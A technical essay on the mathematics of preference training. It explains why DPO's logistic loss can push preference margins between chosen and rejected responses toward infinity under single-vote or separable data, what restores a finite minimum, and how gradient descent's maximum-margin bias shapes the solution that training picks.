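# Why preference training drives models toward unbounded certainty, and what limits it

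## Preference pairs, the logistic loss and three kinds of certainty

Preference training is a late stage in building a language model. Before it, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) across a very large body of text, and developers usually fine-tune it on demonstrations of good answers. In preference training, they take pairs of responses to the same prompt, one of which a judge preferred, and adjust the model so that the preferred response becomes more likely relative to the other. For a prompt x, the model gives each possible response y a probability π(y|x), which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

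Each training example is a preference pair: a prompt, a chosen response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed how to train on such pairs with a single logistic loss, the loss statisticians use for yes-or-no outcomes. The method, DPO, made preference training practical for groups without the engineering staff for reinforcement learning. In *Lecture 6* of a course on post-training, Lambert lists Olmo 3, SmolLM 3, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 and Liquid AI's LFM2 among the 2025 models whose developers used DPO or a variant. Lambert considers DPO a way to get a solid model, but not the best one.

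### From comparisons to rewards

Developers collect comparisons because people give poor absolute scores. In early experiments for *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019), labelers struggled to make consistent fine-grained distinctions when asked for a number. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes training simulated robots and Atari players from comparisons of video clips one or two seconds long. Contractors took three to five seconds to judge each comparison.

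A comparison is only a win or a loss, so turning many of them into scores takes a statistical model. Nearly everyone in this field uses the one that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each competitor a positive strength and sets the probability that one beats another to its share of their combined strength. If the strength is the exponential of a reward r, which can be any real number, the Bradley-Terry model becomes

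$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The function σ is the sigmoid. Christiano and colleagues compare this model to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings estimates how often one beats the other. A reward difference of 0 gives a preference probability of 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, 2 gives 88% and 5 gives 99.3%, but no finite difference gives 100%.

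Only differences between rewards matter, so adding a constant to every reward for a prompt changes nothing. The model also makes log-odds add along a chain of comparisons. If judges prefer A to B 80% of the time and B to C 80% of the time, Bradley-Terry sets the preference for A over C at 94%, however often judges actually prefer A to C. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* that if real preferences break this rule, DPO has an error that no increase in network size can remove.

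Judges also disagree, partly because they make mistakes. Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that a person answers at random, reasoning that people still make errors when one option is far better. That assumption caps the predicted probability at 95%. The loss functions in the later language-model papers have no such cap, though judges still disagree. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which describes OpenAI's early model InstructGPT, reports that about 40 contractors compared responses and that those who produced the training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. If the judges split in the same proportion on every pair, that rate would mean about 84% of them favored the better response, which corresponds to a reward difference of 1.6. A dataset with one vote per pair has no trace of this disagreement, because each label records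 only which response won.

To fit rewards to the votes, developers train a second network, the reward model, to make the observed wins probable. For each pair the loss is

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big).$$

The logistic loss equals 0.69 when the two rewards are equal, 0.13 when the preferred response's reward is higher by 2, and 0.007 when it is higher by 5. The loss keeps falling as this difference grows.

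### Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward model is the first half of the procedure. The second half trains the language model to produce responses that score well, while a penalty holds it near a frozen copy of itself, the reference model. The objective is

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big),$$

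averaged over prompts. The positive number β sets the price of moving away from the reference.

KL stands for the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. It averages the logarithm of the ratio between the two, and its unit is the nat, the natural-logarithm counterpart of the bit. The direction matters. The RLHF penalty is the reverse KL,

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)}\right],$$

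which averages over the trained model's own responses. The forward KL, KL(π_ref ‖ π), swaps the two distributions and averages over the reference model's responses. Lambert, in *Lecture 10*, of the same course, explains the practical difference. A reverse KL charges a model only where it places probability, so a model can drop a response altogether at little cost. A forward KL blows up when the trained model's probability approaches zero on something that the other distribution still produces.

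Ziegler and colleagues wrote that the penalty keeps the language model in the range of outputs where the reward model is reliable. It also preserves coherence, which their labelers did not judge when they rated style, and acts as an entropy bonus, which favors varied output. Rafailov and colleagues likewise say that it prevents the model from collapsing onto single high-reward answers.

### The derivation of DPO

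DPO starts from the RLHF objective and removes both the reward model and the reinforcement learning. Hold the prompt fixed. The objective is then an average, over the model's own responses, of r(x,y) minus β times the log-ratio of trained to reference probability. Dividing by −β turns the maximization into a minimization:

$$\min_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}\right].$$

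The denominator is the reference distribution with each response's probability multiplied by a factor that grows with its reward. Those products do not sum to one. Dividing them by their sum, Z(x), gives a proper distribution:

$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

The quantity to minimize is now KL(π ‖ π\*) minus log Z(x), and Z(x) does not depend on π. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the optimum is π\*.

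This closed form is hard to use directly, because Z(x) sums over every response the model could possibly write. Rafailov and colleagues instead ran the formula backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

So the reward of a response is β times a log-ratio of probabilities, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Bradley-Terry uses reward differences, and both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so the awkward term cancels. What remains inside the sigmoid is β times the quantity

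$$h = \log \frac{\pi(y_w|x)}{\pi(y_l|x)} - \log \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l|x)}.$$

This is the log-ratio gap, in nats: how much further the trained model favors the chosen response over the rejected one than the reference model does. The product βh is the preference margin, and it plays the part of the reward difference. Replacing the unknown optimum with the model in training gives the DPO loss,

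$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma(\beta h)\big],$$

averaged over the training pairs. Computing it takes four numbers per pair, the log-probabilities of both responses under both models. Training normally starts from the reference model, so h starts at 0 and the loss at 0.69.

According to *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024), DPO and RLHF have the same optimum when Bradley-Terry fits the preferences perfectly and the reward model attains its own optimum. Both conditions concern the full distribution of preferences. A training set is a finite sample from that distribution, usually with one vote per pair, so the derivation does not guarantee that the two methods share an optimum on it.

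For the size of the training steps one needs the gradient, the direction in which a small change of the weights θ raises the loss fastest:

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\beta\, \mathbb{E}\Big[\sigma(-\beta h)\,\big(\nabla_\theta \log \pi(y_w|x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi(y_l|x)\big)\Big].$$

Training steps move against the gradient of the loss, so each pair pushes the probability of the chosen response up and that of the rejected response down. The factor σ(−βh) sets the strength of this push. It is 0.5 at the start of training, 0.12 at a margin of 2 and 0.007 at a margin of 5, and it rises toward 1 for pairs that the model ranks wrongly. Rafailov and colleagues regard this weighting as essential because a simpler version without it could make the language model degenerate. The factor shrinks as the margin grows but never reaches zero at a finite margin, so a pair that the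 model already ranks correctly keeps pushing in the same direction.

The smaller β is, the larger the gap h must grow before the gradient of the logistic loss fades. Rafailov and colleagues used 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarization. At β = 0.1, a predicted preference of 99% needs a margin of 4.6, which means a gap of 46 nats. A gap that size multiplies the odds between the two responses by about 10²⁰. Because h adds up over tokens, cutting the probability of every token in a 200-token rejected response by about a fifth is enough to produce it.

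### Three meanings of certainty

People say that preference training makes models "more certain", and the phrase can refer to at least three measurable things.

One kind of certainty is the implied preference probability, σ(βh), which estimates from the model's log-ratios how likely a judge is to pick the chosen response over the rejected one. Wills and colleagues show that the ideal margin, βh, equals the true log-odds of the preference. It is 1.39 if 80% of judges favor a response and infinite if all of them do.

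Another kind of certainty is the concentration of the output distribution. A concentrated model puts most of its probability on a few responses and gives nearly the same text each time someone repeats a prompt. Concentration is a property of all the responses together, and it can be extreme even when the implied preference is mild. Suppose the true reward difference between two responses is 1, so that 73% of judges prefer the better one. At β = 0.1, the exact RLHF optimum multiplies the reference model's odds of producing the better response rather than the worse one by e¹⁰, about 22,000. If the reference model produced the two equally often, the optimal model almost never produces the worse one. This is the correct solution to the RLHF objective when β is small.

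The last is confidence in factual answers, set against how often the answers are right. Agreement between the two is calibration. A model that gives its answers an average probability of 90% and gets 70% of them right is overconfident; one that gives 90% and gets 90% right is well calibrated, however concentrated its output. Preference labels have only a loose connection to any of this. The InstructGPT labelers put helpfulness to the user first when they judged training data, and put truthfulness and harmlessness first only in the final evaluations. A pair may also hold two responses with the same correct answer, one of them better worded. Training can widen the gap between those two without touching the model's confidence in the fact. (Wills and colleagues also write of "calibration", but they mean a link between the logistic loss and the accuracy of preference predictions.)

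A numerical example comparing two models that training might produce shows how much these can differ. For one prompt, the reference model gives the chosen and the rejected response a probability of 0.10 each, which leaves 0.80 for all other responses. Both models are trained with β = 0.1.

| | Chosen | Rejected | All other responses | h | σ(βh) | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
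| Reference model | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Trained model A | 0.05 | 0.0001 | 0.9499 | 6.2 | 0.65 | 0.13 | 0.62 |
| Trained model B | 0.90 | 0.0018 | 0.0982 | 6.2 | 0.65 | 1.76 | 1.86 |

(The KL figures assume that the other responses keep their relative proportions.)

In model A, the chosen response has lost half its probability and the rejected response has lost 99.9% of its own. The ratio between them has therefore risen from 1 to 500, and h is the natural logarithm of 500, about 6.2. Model B has the same ratio, so it has the same h, but it produces the chosen response nine times out of ten. DPO gives both models the same loss on this pair and the same gradient weight, 0.35, which is still 70% of its starting value. Lambert warns that the pattern in model A, where the margin widens while the chosen response becomes less likely, occurs in real training runs.

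The two models differ in the KL columns but not in h. In model A, the rejected response nearly disappears, which adds 0.69 nats to the forward KL but almost nothing to the reverse KL, because the trained model hardly ever samples that response. The table contains no information about factual confidence. In model A, 95% of the probability is on responses outside the pair, which could be one wrong answer or a thousand phrasings of the right one.

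The loss can also fall while the model still favors the wrong response. If the reference model gives the chosen response a probability of 0.01 and the rejected one 0.20, and training moves these to 0.05 and 0.10, then h is 2.3, but the rejected response is still twice as likely as the chosen one. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, call the set of such models an undesirable solution space. They also argue that DPO and RLHF then have different objectives, which seems too strong, since Z(x) cancels whichever response the optimal model favors. But they are right that a positive h shows only an improvement over the reference model, and a model can improve a lot on a poor reference and still favor the wrong response.

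DPO's loss on each pair depends only on βh. If the model can rank every training pair correctly and keep widening the gaps, the loss keeps falling and σ(βh) climbs toward 1. The loss has no term for the other two kinds of certainty, which change only as a side effect of updates to the weights that all responses share. The same rise in h can occur whether the model's distribution is concentrated or diffuse, and whether its answers are right or wrong.

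## When the loss has no finite minimum

Whether a margin ever stops growing depends on the votes behind it. Take one prompt with two responses, A and B, and suppose that an unlimited number of judges vote on them, a share η of whom prefer A. Let u stand for the preference margin βh of A over B. The average logistic loss is then

$$\eta \log(1+e^{-u}) + (1-\eta)\log(1+e^{u}),$$

and its slope with respect to u is σ(u) − η. The slope is zero where the implied preference matches the real one, at

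$$u^* = \log\frac{\eta}{1-\eta}.$$

Wills and colleagues identify this log-odds as the ideal margin. If 80% of judges prefer A, the loss is 0.50 at the ideal margin of 1.39 and 0.65 at a margin of 3, because the larger margin increases the loss from the dissenting 20% by more than it reduces the loss from the majority. The minimum lies at infinity only if η is exactly 0 or 1, so with unlimited data, any disagreement among the judges keeps the best margin finite.

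### One vote per pair

In a real dataset, vote counts take the place of η in this formula. *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) gives the DPO loss in both forms, one using the number of wins for each ordered pair and the other using the true probabilities. If A wins k of n votes, the margin that minimizes the loss on that pair is log(k/(n−k)). With a single vote, this is plus or minus infinity whatever η is, unless label smoothing replaces the vote with a softer target.

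In *Iterative Data Smoothing*, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024) consider three responses whose true rewards are 1, 0 and 0. The dataset compares the first with the second 1,000 times and the first with the third only once. The 1,000 comparisons bring the fitted reward difference between the first two responses close to its true value of 1. The third response wins its single comparison with probability 0.27. Whichever response wins, the fitted difference between the first and third is infinite. If the third wins, the difference also has the wrong sign, and a model that maximizes the fitted reward produces the third response, whose true reward is 0.

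A larger dataset does not necessarily help. For a fixed list of responses and fixed rates of comparison, the fitted rewards converge to the true ones as votes accumulate. But Zhu and colleagues also prove that for every dataset size above 500 there is a three-response problem in which, with probability at least 9%, the fitted rewards perform arbitrarily badly on new comparisons. They make one comparison so rare that it appears about once, however large the dataset. Preference datasets for language models resemble this second case, since they usually grow by adding new prompts with new responses, and each new pair gets a single vote.

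Collecting more votes per pair makes unanimity less likely, but slowly. If 80% of judges prefer A, two independent votes agree 68% of the time, five agree 33% of the time and ten agree 11% of the time. In a dataset of 10,000 such pairs with five votes each, about 3,300 would still be unanimous. *Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley–Terry model* (2026) bounds the chance that every compared pair has votes on both sides. For ten items whose Bradley-Terry strengths differ by at most a factor of four, that chance is at least 99.9% with 50 votes on each pair. Few preference datasets have close to that many. In *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024) expect one annotation per pair in many practical situations, or at most a few.

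Extra votes also don't help if the judge is deterministic. A fixed reward model that always picks the response with the higher score makes η equal to 0 or 1 for every pair, so the ideal margin is infinite even with unlimited data. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) analyzes a common recipe of this kind. Developers sample N responses to a prompt, mark the best one as chosen, and mark either the worst or a random other one as rejected. The same response wins every time a given pair is compared, so if nothing bounds the reward function, the loss has no finite minimizer.

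Taking the rejected response from a fresh, independent draw makes the ideal margin finite. The rejected response will then sometimes be better than the chosen one, so the same pair can occur in both orders. When no single response has much probability, the ideal margin is roughly (N−1) log(F/F′), where F and F′ are the shares of the model's responses that score no higher than the chosen and rejected responses, respectively. For N = 4, the ideal margin of a response at the 90th percentile over one at the 50th is 1.76, which corresponds to a preference of 85%.

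### Separable data

So far, each pair's margin could change independently. In a model, all the margins depend on the same weights, so raising one may lower another. The simplest case is a linear model, in which the margin of pair i is w·zᵢ, where w is the weight vector and zᵢ is the chosen response's feature vector minus the rejected response's. The data are separable if some w gives every pair a positive margin.

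Let δ be the smallest of those margins. Multiplying w by a number α multiplies every margin by α, so the average loss is at most

$$\log(1+e^{-\alpha\delta}).$$

With δ = 1, this bound is 0.31 at α = 1, 0.0067 at α = 5 and 0.000045 at α = 10, and it approaches zero as α grows. But the logistic loss is positive at every finite margin, so no finite weights bring it to zero. From any finite weights, a small step in the direction of the separating w raises every margin and so lowers the loss on every pair. The slope of the total loss in that direction is therefore never zero, so the loss has no stationary point where training could settle.

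Mohri and Zhong (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, prove a version of this for DPO. They assume a finite set of pairs, labels that are deterministic and do not contradict one another, and a model that ranks every pair correctly by its logits, the raw scores that it exponentiates and normalizes to get probabilities. They also assume that multiplying all the logits by any positive number gives another model of the permitted kind. Write s(y) for the logit of response y. After scaling by α, the normalizing constant cancels from the ratio of the two probabilities, and the log-ratio gap is

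$$h = \alpha\,\big(s(y_w)-s(y_l)\big) - \log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l|x)}.$$

The second term is fixed, so even when the reference model strongly favors the chosen response and makes that term large, a large enough α outweighs it. As α grows, h goes to infinity on every pair at once.

The published proof also includes the claim that the probability of the chosen response goes to 1, which does not follow from the assumptions. Scaling concentrates probability on the response with the highest logit, which may be outside the pair. The theorem still holds because the unbounded gap depends only on the difference between two logits. Its condition on the labels is also weaker than it looks. A training set with one vote per pair and no repeated responses always satisfies it, even if the judges would have split 55 to 45 on every pair.

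Mohri and Zhong see unbounded margins as an advantage because they guarantee that a low loss goes with a correct ranking. Their main result is that a low loss guarantees nothing about the ranking when a model can only give nearly identical scores to some pairs of responses, such as near-synonyms. This result doesn't apply to a model with freely scalable logits, because scaling magnifies any difference, however small. If each label is a single vote, scaling also magnifies the judges' accidental choices.

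The scaling assumption fits a language model only loosely, because it has logits for tokens and not for whole responses. Multiplying the weights of its last layer by α sharpens every next-token distribution. For large α, the log-probability of a response is then roughly −α times its total shortfall. A token's shortfall is how far its logit lies below the highest logit at that position, and the total is the sum over the response's tokens. The gaps grow without limit if the chosen response has the smaller total shortfall in every pair. A network that had memorized one chosen response per prompt would meet this condition, because each token of that response would be the most likely at its position, making the total shortfall zero.

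Fisch and colleagues reach the same conclusion with a model that has one free parameter per response. If no response occurs in more than one pair, minimizing the DPO loss sends the probability ratio in every pair to infinity, for any positive β. They argue that this model is closer to practice than it seems, because a language model has billions of parameters, far more than its training pairs. Theorems about learning from finite data can rule out this divergence by assumption. For their finite-sample guarantees, for example, Wills and colleagues exclude unanimous preferences and clip every score to a fixed range.

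### What restores a finite minimum

The loss has a finite minimum only if preference pairs conflict with one another. Candès and Sur (2018), in *The Phase Transition for the Existence of the Maximum Likelihood Estimate*, state the exact criterion for logistic regression, which they credit to Albert and Anderson. The loss has a finite minimum if and only if the data overlap, meaning that any direction of the weights that ranks one example correctly ranks another wrongly.

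The simplest kind of overlap is a pair in which each response received some votes. One dissenting vote makes that pair's margin finite, although a 99-to-1 split still requires a gap of 46 nats at β = 0.1.

A cycle of preferences also gives the loss a finite minimum. Suppose one judge prefers A to B, another prefers B to C and a third prefers C to A. Bradley-Terry margins are differences of rewards, so the three margins sum to zero and cannot all be positive. Raising one lowers at least one of the others, and because the logistic loss is convex, the total loss is lowest when all three responses have the same reward. Every margin is then 0 and every pair has a loss of 0.69. Without the third vote, the loss keeps falling as the margins of A over B and B over C grow, so both go to infinity.

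Ford published the general rule in 1957, and *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022) restates it. If an arrow runs from each item to every item it has beaten at least once, a finite solution exists if and only if a path of arrows leads from every item to every other. A response that wins all its comparisons fails this condition, and *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (2021) notes that its fitted score is then infinite. Butler, in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, treats Bradley-Terry as a special case of logistic regression and points out that the fitted probability of some outcomes can be exactly 0 or 1 in such cases.

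Cycles are probably common in human preferences. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves, under mild assumptions, that the probability of at least one cycle approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of responses grows. But a cycle limits the margins only if the training set contains it. A dataset with one comparison per prompt cannot contain a cycle, and neither can pairs taken from one judge's ranking of several responses.

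A model may also be too small to satisfy every vote, even when the votes are consistent. Gopalan and colleagues give an example with three responses and a single parameter θ, in which the probabilities are proportional to $e^{\theta}$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1. The true order, from best to worst, is second, first, third. Raising θ correctly favors the first response over the third, but it also favors both over the second. With a uniform reference and one correct vote on each of the three pairs, the total loss is smallest at βθ ≈ −0.76. The second response then beats the first by a margin of 1.51 and the third by 0.76, but the first loses to the third by 0.76, although it should win. The margins are finite because the model cannot represent the true order. Gopalan and colleagues show that if comparisons of the first and third responses dominate the data, DPO can even rank the first above the second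 and end with a lower average reward than the reference model.

Candès and Sur cite Cover's classical result that, for a linear model and a large dataset with coin-flip labels, separation is nearly certain once the number of parameters exceeds half the number of examples, and nearly impossible below that. They extend this to labels that depend on the features, which they assume are Gaussian, and find that separation takes fewer parameters as the dependence grows stronger. In simulations with 4,000 examples, the change from overlap to separation was sharp and occurred where their formula predicts.

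A model with a billion trainable weights and 100,000 preference pairs has 10,000 weights per pair, far above Cover's threshold of one weight for every two pairs. The comparison is only suggestive, because a neural network is not a linear model with Gaussian features. Model size also affects whether similar prompts conflict. If two nearly identical prompts have opposite votes, a small model may have to treat them alike, while a large one can learn the difference and widen both margins.

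### The growth of a single margin

The speed of this growth is easy to calculate in the smallest case, where a prompt has only two responses, the reference model gives each a probability of one half, and a single vote favors the first. The trained model has one logit for each response and starts from the reference, so h is the difference between the two logits. Training follows gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, and the time t is the learning rate times the number of steps.

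The loss raises the chosen logit at a rate of βσ(−βh) and lowers the rejected one at the same rate. The gap therefore grows at twice that rate, and for the margin u = βh,

$$\frac{du}{dt} = \frac{2\beta^2}{1+e^{u}}.$$

Multiplying by 1 + e^u and integrating from u = 0 gives

$$u + e^{u} = 1 + 2\beta^2 t.$$

Since the right side grows without limit, so does the margin u. Once e^u is much larger than u, the margin is close to log(2β²t), and each tenfold increase in training time adds about 2.3 to it. The table lists exact solutions. Its last column is for a different dataset, in which the same pair has four votes for the first response and one for the second, and the loss is averaged over all five.

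| Time t | Margin βh, β = 0.1 | Gap h, β = 0.1 | Odds, β = 0.1 | Gap h, β = 1 | Odds, β = 1 | Gap h, β = 0.1, votes 4 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.79 | 7.9 | 2,800 | 5.3 | 200 | 4.7 |
| 1,000 | 2.90 | 29.0 | 4 × 10¹² | 7.6 | 2,000 | 13.5 |
| 10,000 | 5.28 | 52.8 | 8 × 10²² | 9.9 | 20,000 | 13.9 |
| 100,000 | 7.60 | 76.0 | 10³³ | 12.2 | 200,000 | 13.9 |

(The odds are those of producing the chosen response rather than the rejected one.)

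With a single vote, the margin never stops growing, but it slows so much that it might appear to have stopped on a training chart. At β = 0.1, the loss falls from 0.005 to 0.0005 between t = 10,000 and t = 100,000, a change few people would notice. Over the same period, the gap grows by 23 nats and the odds by a factor of ten billion.

With the smaller β, the margin grows more slowly but the odds eventually grow faster. The gap is wider with β = 1 at the start of training, but the run with β = 0.1 overtakes it at about t = 50. The loss multiplies the gap by β, so with β = 0.1 the gradient shrinks more slowly as the gap widens. The gap keeps growing with either value of β.

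When the votes split 4 to 1, the gap settles at 13.9 nats, and further training doesn't change it. With β = 0.1, that gap gives a margin of 1.39, which implies a preference of 80%, matching the votes. The odds are 4¹⁰, or about a million to 1, whereas they would be only 4 to 1 if β were 1.

### A nonzero gradient on every pair

The argument that DPO diverges needs separability as well as a gradient weight, σ(−βh), that never reaches zero. If the data are separable, some direction in parameter space raises every margin, so the gradients cannot cancel. The example with five votes is not separable, and DPO does not diverge there. At a margin of 1.39, each of the four votes for the first response has a weight of 0.2, for a total of 0.8. The one vote for the second response has a weight of 0.8 in the opposite direction, so the gradients sum to zero even though each is nonzero.

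*The Crucial Role of Samplers in Online Direct Preference Optimization* (Shi, Zhou and Du, 2025) proves that DPO's margins converge to the true reward differences when the loss contains true preference probabilities instead of single votes. The proof assumes rewards between 0 and 1, one logit per response, uniform sampling of pairs and a suitable learning rate. After T steps of gradient descent, every margin is within 0.588^T of the true reward difference, so the error is below 0.005 after ten steps. The same loss function and training algorithm diverge on a single vote.

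Real datasets are likely to contain conflict in some places and none in others. *Risk and parameter convergence of logistic regression* (Ji and Telgarsky, 2018) shows what gradient descent does to a linear model on such data. Any dataset divides uniquely into a part that the model can separate without affecting the rest, and a remainder in which improving the fit to one example worsens the fit to another. The weights converge to a unique finite optimum in the directions that affect the remainder, and grow in proportion to log t in the others, where t is the number of training steps. A few contested pairs therefore do not prevent unbounded certainty on the uncontested ones, because the weights still go to infinity if any direction raises some margins and lowers none. Their direction converges as they grow, as *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues,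 2018) had shown for fully separable data.

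## Which solution training picks as margins grow

In a linear model, the direction of the weight vector determines which response the model prefers, and its length determines how strongly. When one direction ranks every pair correctly, many others usually do too. The logistic loss goes to zero as the weights grow along any of these directions, so it does not determine which one training picks. That depends on the training algorithm, whose tendency to favor some solutions over others is called its implicit bias.

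### The maximum-margin direction

Soudry and colleagues worked out the bias of gradient descent on a linear model. As before, let zᵢ be the chosen response's features minus the rejected one's, so that pair i has the margin w·zᵢ. If the data are separable, the weights after t steps are

$$w(t) = \hat{w}\,\log t + \rho(t), \qquad \hat{w} = \arg\min_w \|w\|^2 \;\text{ subject to }\; w\cdot z_i \ge 1 \text{ for every } i.$$

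The remainder ρ(t) stays bounded for almost every dataset and grows no faster than log log t in the exceptions. The first term eventually becomes much larger than it, so the direction of w(t) converges to that of ŵ, the shortest weight vector that gives every pair a margin of at least 1. This is called the maximum-margin direction because, among all vectors of length one, the one pointing this way makes the smallest margin as large as possible. Support vector machines, an older kind of classifier, are designed to compute it. Gradient descent converges to it from any starting point and with any sufficiently small step size.

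This follows from the tail of the loss, where a pair with a large margin m has a gradient weight close to e^(−m). If two pairs have margins of 5 and 10, the first has about 150 times the gradient weight of the second. If both margins double, the ratio rises to about 22,000. As the model's weights grow, nearly all of the gradient therefore comes from the pairs with the smallest margins, the support pairs. Each step adds a positive combination of their feature vectors to the model's weights, which eventually point in the direction of such a combination. Because this combination uses only support pairs and has no negative coefficients, it satisfies the optimality conditions for ŵ.

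For example, suppose a linear model has two features, accuracy and length, and is trained on 100 pairs. In 99 of them, the chosen response is one unit more accurate than the rejected one and equally long, so z = (1, 0). The last pair is mislabelled, so its chosen response is one unit less accurate and one unit longer, giving z = (−1, 1). For every margin to reach 1, the weight on accuracy must be at least 1, and the weight on length must exceed it by at least 1. The smallest weight vector that meets both conditions is ŵ = (1, 2), which weights length twice as heavily as accuracy. Without the mislabelled pair, ŵ would be (1, 0).

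| Time t | Weight on accuracy | Weight on length | Length ÷ accuracy | Mislabelled pair's share of accumulated gradient weight | Margin for that pair's true order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.1 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 16% | 3.2 |
| 10 | 5.5 | 6.4 | 1.2 | 35% | −0.9 |
| 100 | 8.0 | 11.9 | 1.5 | 37% | −3.8 |
| 10,000 | 12.7 | 21.2 | 1.7 | 38% | −8.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 17.3 | 30.4 | 1.8 | 39% | −13.1 |
| Limit | ∞ | ∞ | 2 | 40% | −∞ |

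(Gradient flow from zero weights on the sum of the 100 losses.)

The mislabelled pair starts with 1% of the gradient weight, like every other pair. The 99 correct pairs soon have large margins and contribute almost nothing to the gradient, while the wrong one keeps a weight near 1 until the model fits it. By t = 10, length counts for more than accuracy. Adding correct pairs delays this but does not prevent it, because ŵ is (1, 2) whether there are 99 of them or 99,000.

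The direction in the example also converges slowly. Increasing training time a hundredfold, from 10,000 to a million, moves the ratio only from 1.67 to 1.76. Soudry and colleagues proved that for almost every dataset, the distance between the current direction and the maximum-margin one shrinks like 1/log t, so halving it requires squaring the number of steps. The loss falls much faster, like 1/t, so the training curve can look flat while the direction is still changing.

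The last column of the table also illustrates a general result. If the maximum-margin direction misranks even one held-out example, the held-out loss eventually rises like log t, because the model grows more confident in that mistake. Soudry and colleagues saw this pattern in a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images. Between epochs 50 and 4,000 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), the error rate on held-out images fell from 12.4% to 8.9%, but the held-out loss rose from 0.52 to 1.18. They advise watching the error rate, since the loss rises only because the weights grow longer, not because the classifier gets worse. That advice is reasonable for a classifier, which outputs its top-ranked label, but a language model samples from its probabilities, so longer weights change what it writes even when every ranking stays the same.

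### Which losses have this bias

Other losses that fall toward zero without reaching it also send the weights of a separable problem to infinity, but not always in the same direction. In *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, Nacson, Lee and colleagues (2019) prove that gradient descent ends in the maximum-margin direction when the slope of the loss shrinks faster than any power of the margin, as it does for the logistic, exponential and probit losses. The proof assumes some technical conditions, including that the weights and gradients settle into a direction.

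If the slope of the loss falls like a power of the margin, the easy pairs keep influencing the direction of the solution however large the margins become. With a slope that falls like 1/m², for example, a pair with twice the smallest margin always has a quarter as much influence as the pair with the smallest margin. With the hinge loss, which is exactly zero beyond a margin of 1, gradient descent typically stops at a finite solution that depends on where it started.

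With fixed step sizes, the fastest convergence Nacson and colleagues found was for losses with an exponential tail, and even that rate is only 1/log t. DPO's loss has an exponential tail because it is derived from the Bradley-Terry model.

### From linear models to DPO

A language model's log-probabilities are not linear in its weights, but for small enough changes they are nearly so. Sasaki and Sato (2026), in *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization*, use this to apply the theorem to DPO. Their starting point is the gradient feature of a pair,

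$$\Phi_i = \beta\,\big(\nabla_\theta \log \pi(y_w|x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi(y_l|x)\big),$$

which they compute at the starting weights. It is the direction of weight change that widens the pair's preference margin fastest. If training starts from the reference model and changes the weights by Δθ, the margin is approximately Φᵢ·Δθ. The gradient feature thus takes the place of zᵢ, and DPO becomes logistic regression with one feature vector per pair.

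Under gradient flow, the total change after time T is

$$\Delta\theta(T) = \sum_i A_i(T)\,\Phi_i, \qquad A_i(T) = \int_0^T \sigma(-\beta h_i)\,dt.$$

A pair's influence on the final weights is therefore its gradient weight, accumulated over the whole run. By a lemma that Sasaki and Sato take from Soudry and colleagues, if some Δθ gives every pair a positive linearized margin, the direction of Δθ(T) converges to the maximum-margin direction for the gradient features. That direction is a combination of only the support pairs' features.

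This condition is easy to meet when a model has far more weights than training pairs, as language models usually do.

The number of support pairs is harder to determine, but Sasaki and Sato derive an upper bound from the matrix of inner products between gradient features. The bound is λ/γ², where λ is the matrix's largest eigenvalue and γ is the smallest margin along the maximum-margin direction. For 100 pairs from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of human judgments about helpfulness and harmlessness, they report bounds of 14 support pairs in GPT-2 Small and 11 in GPT-2 Medium.

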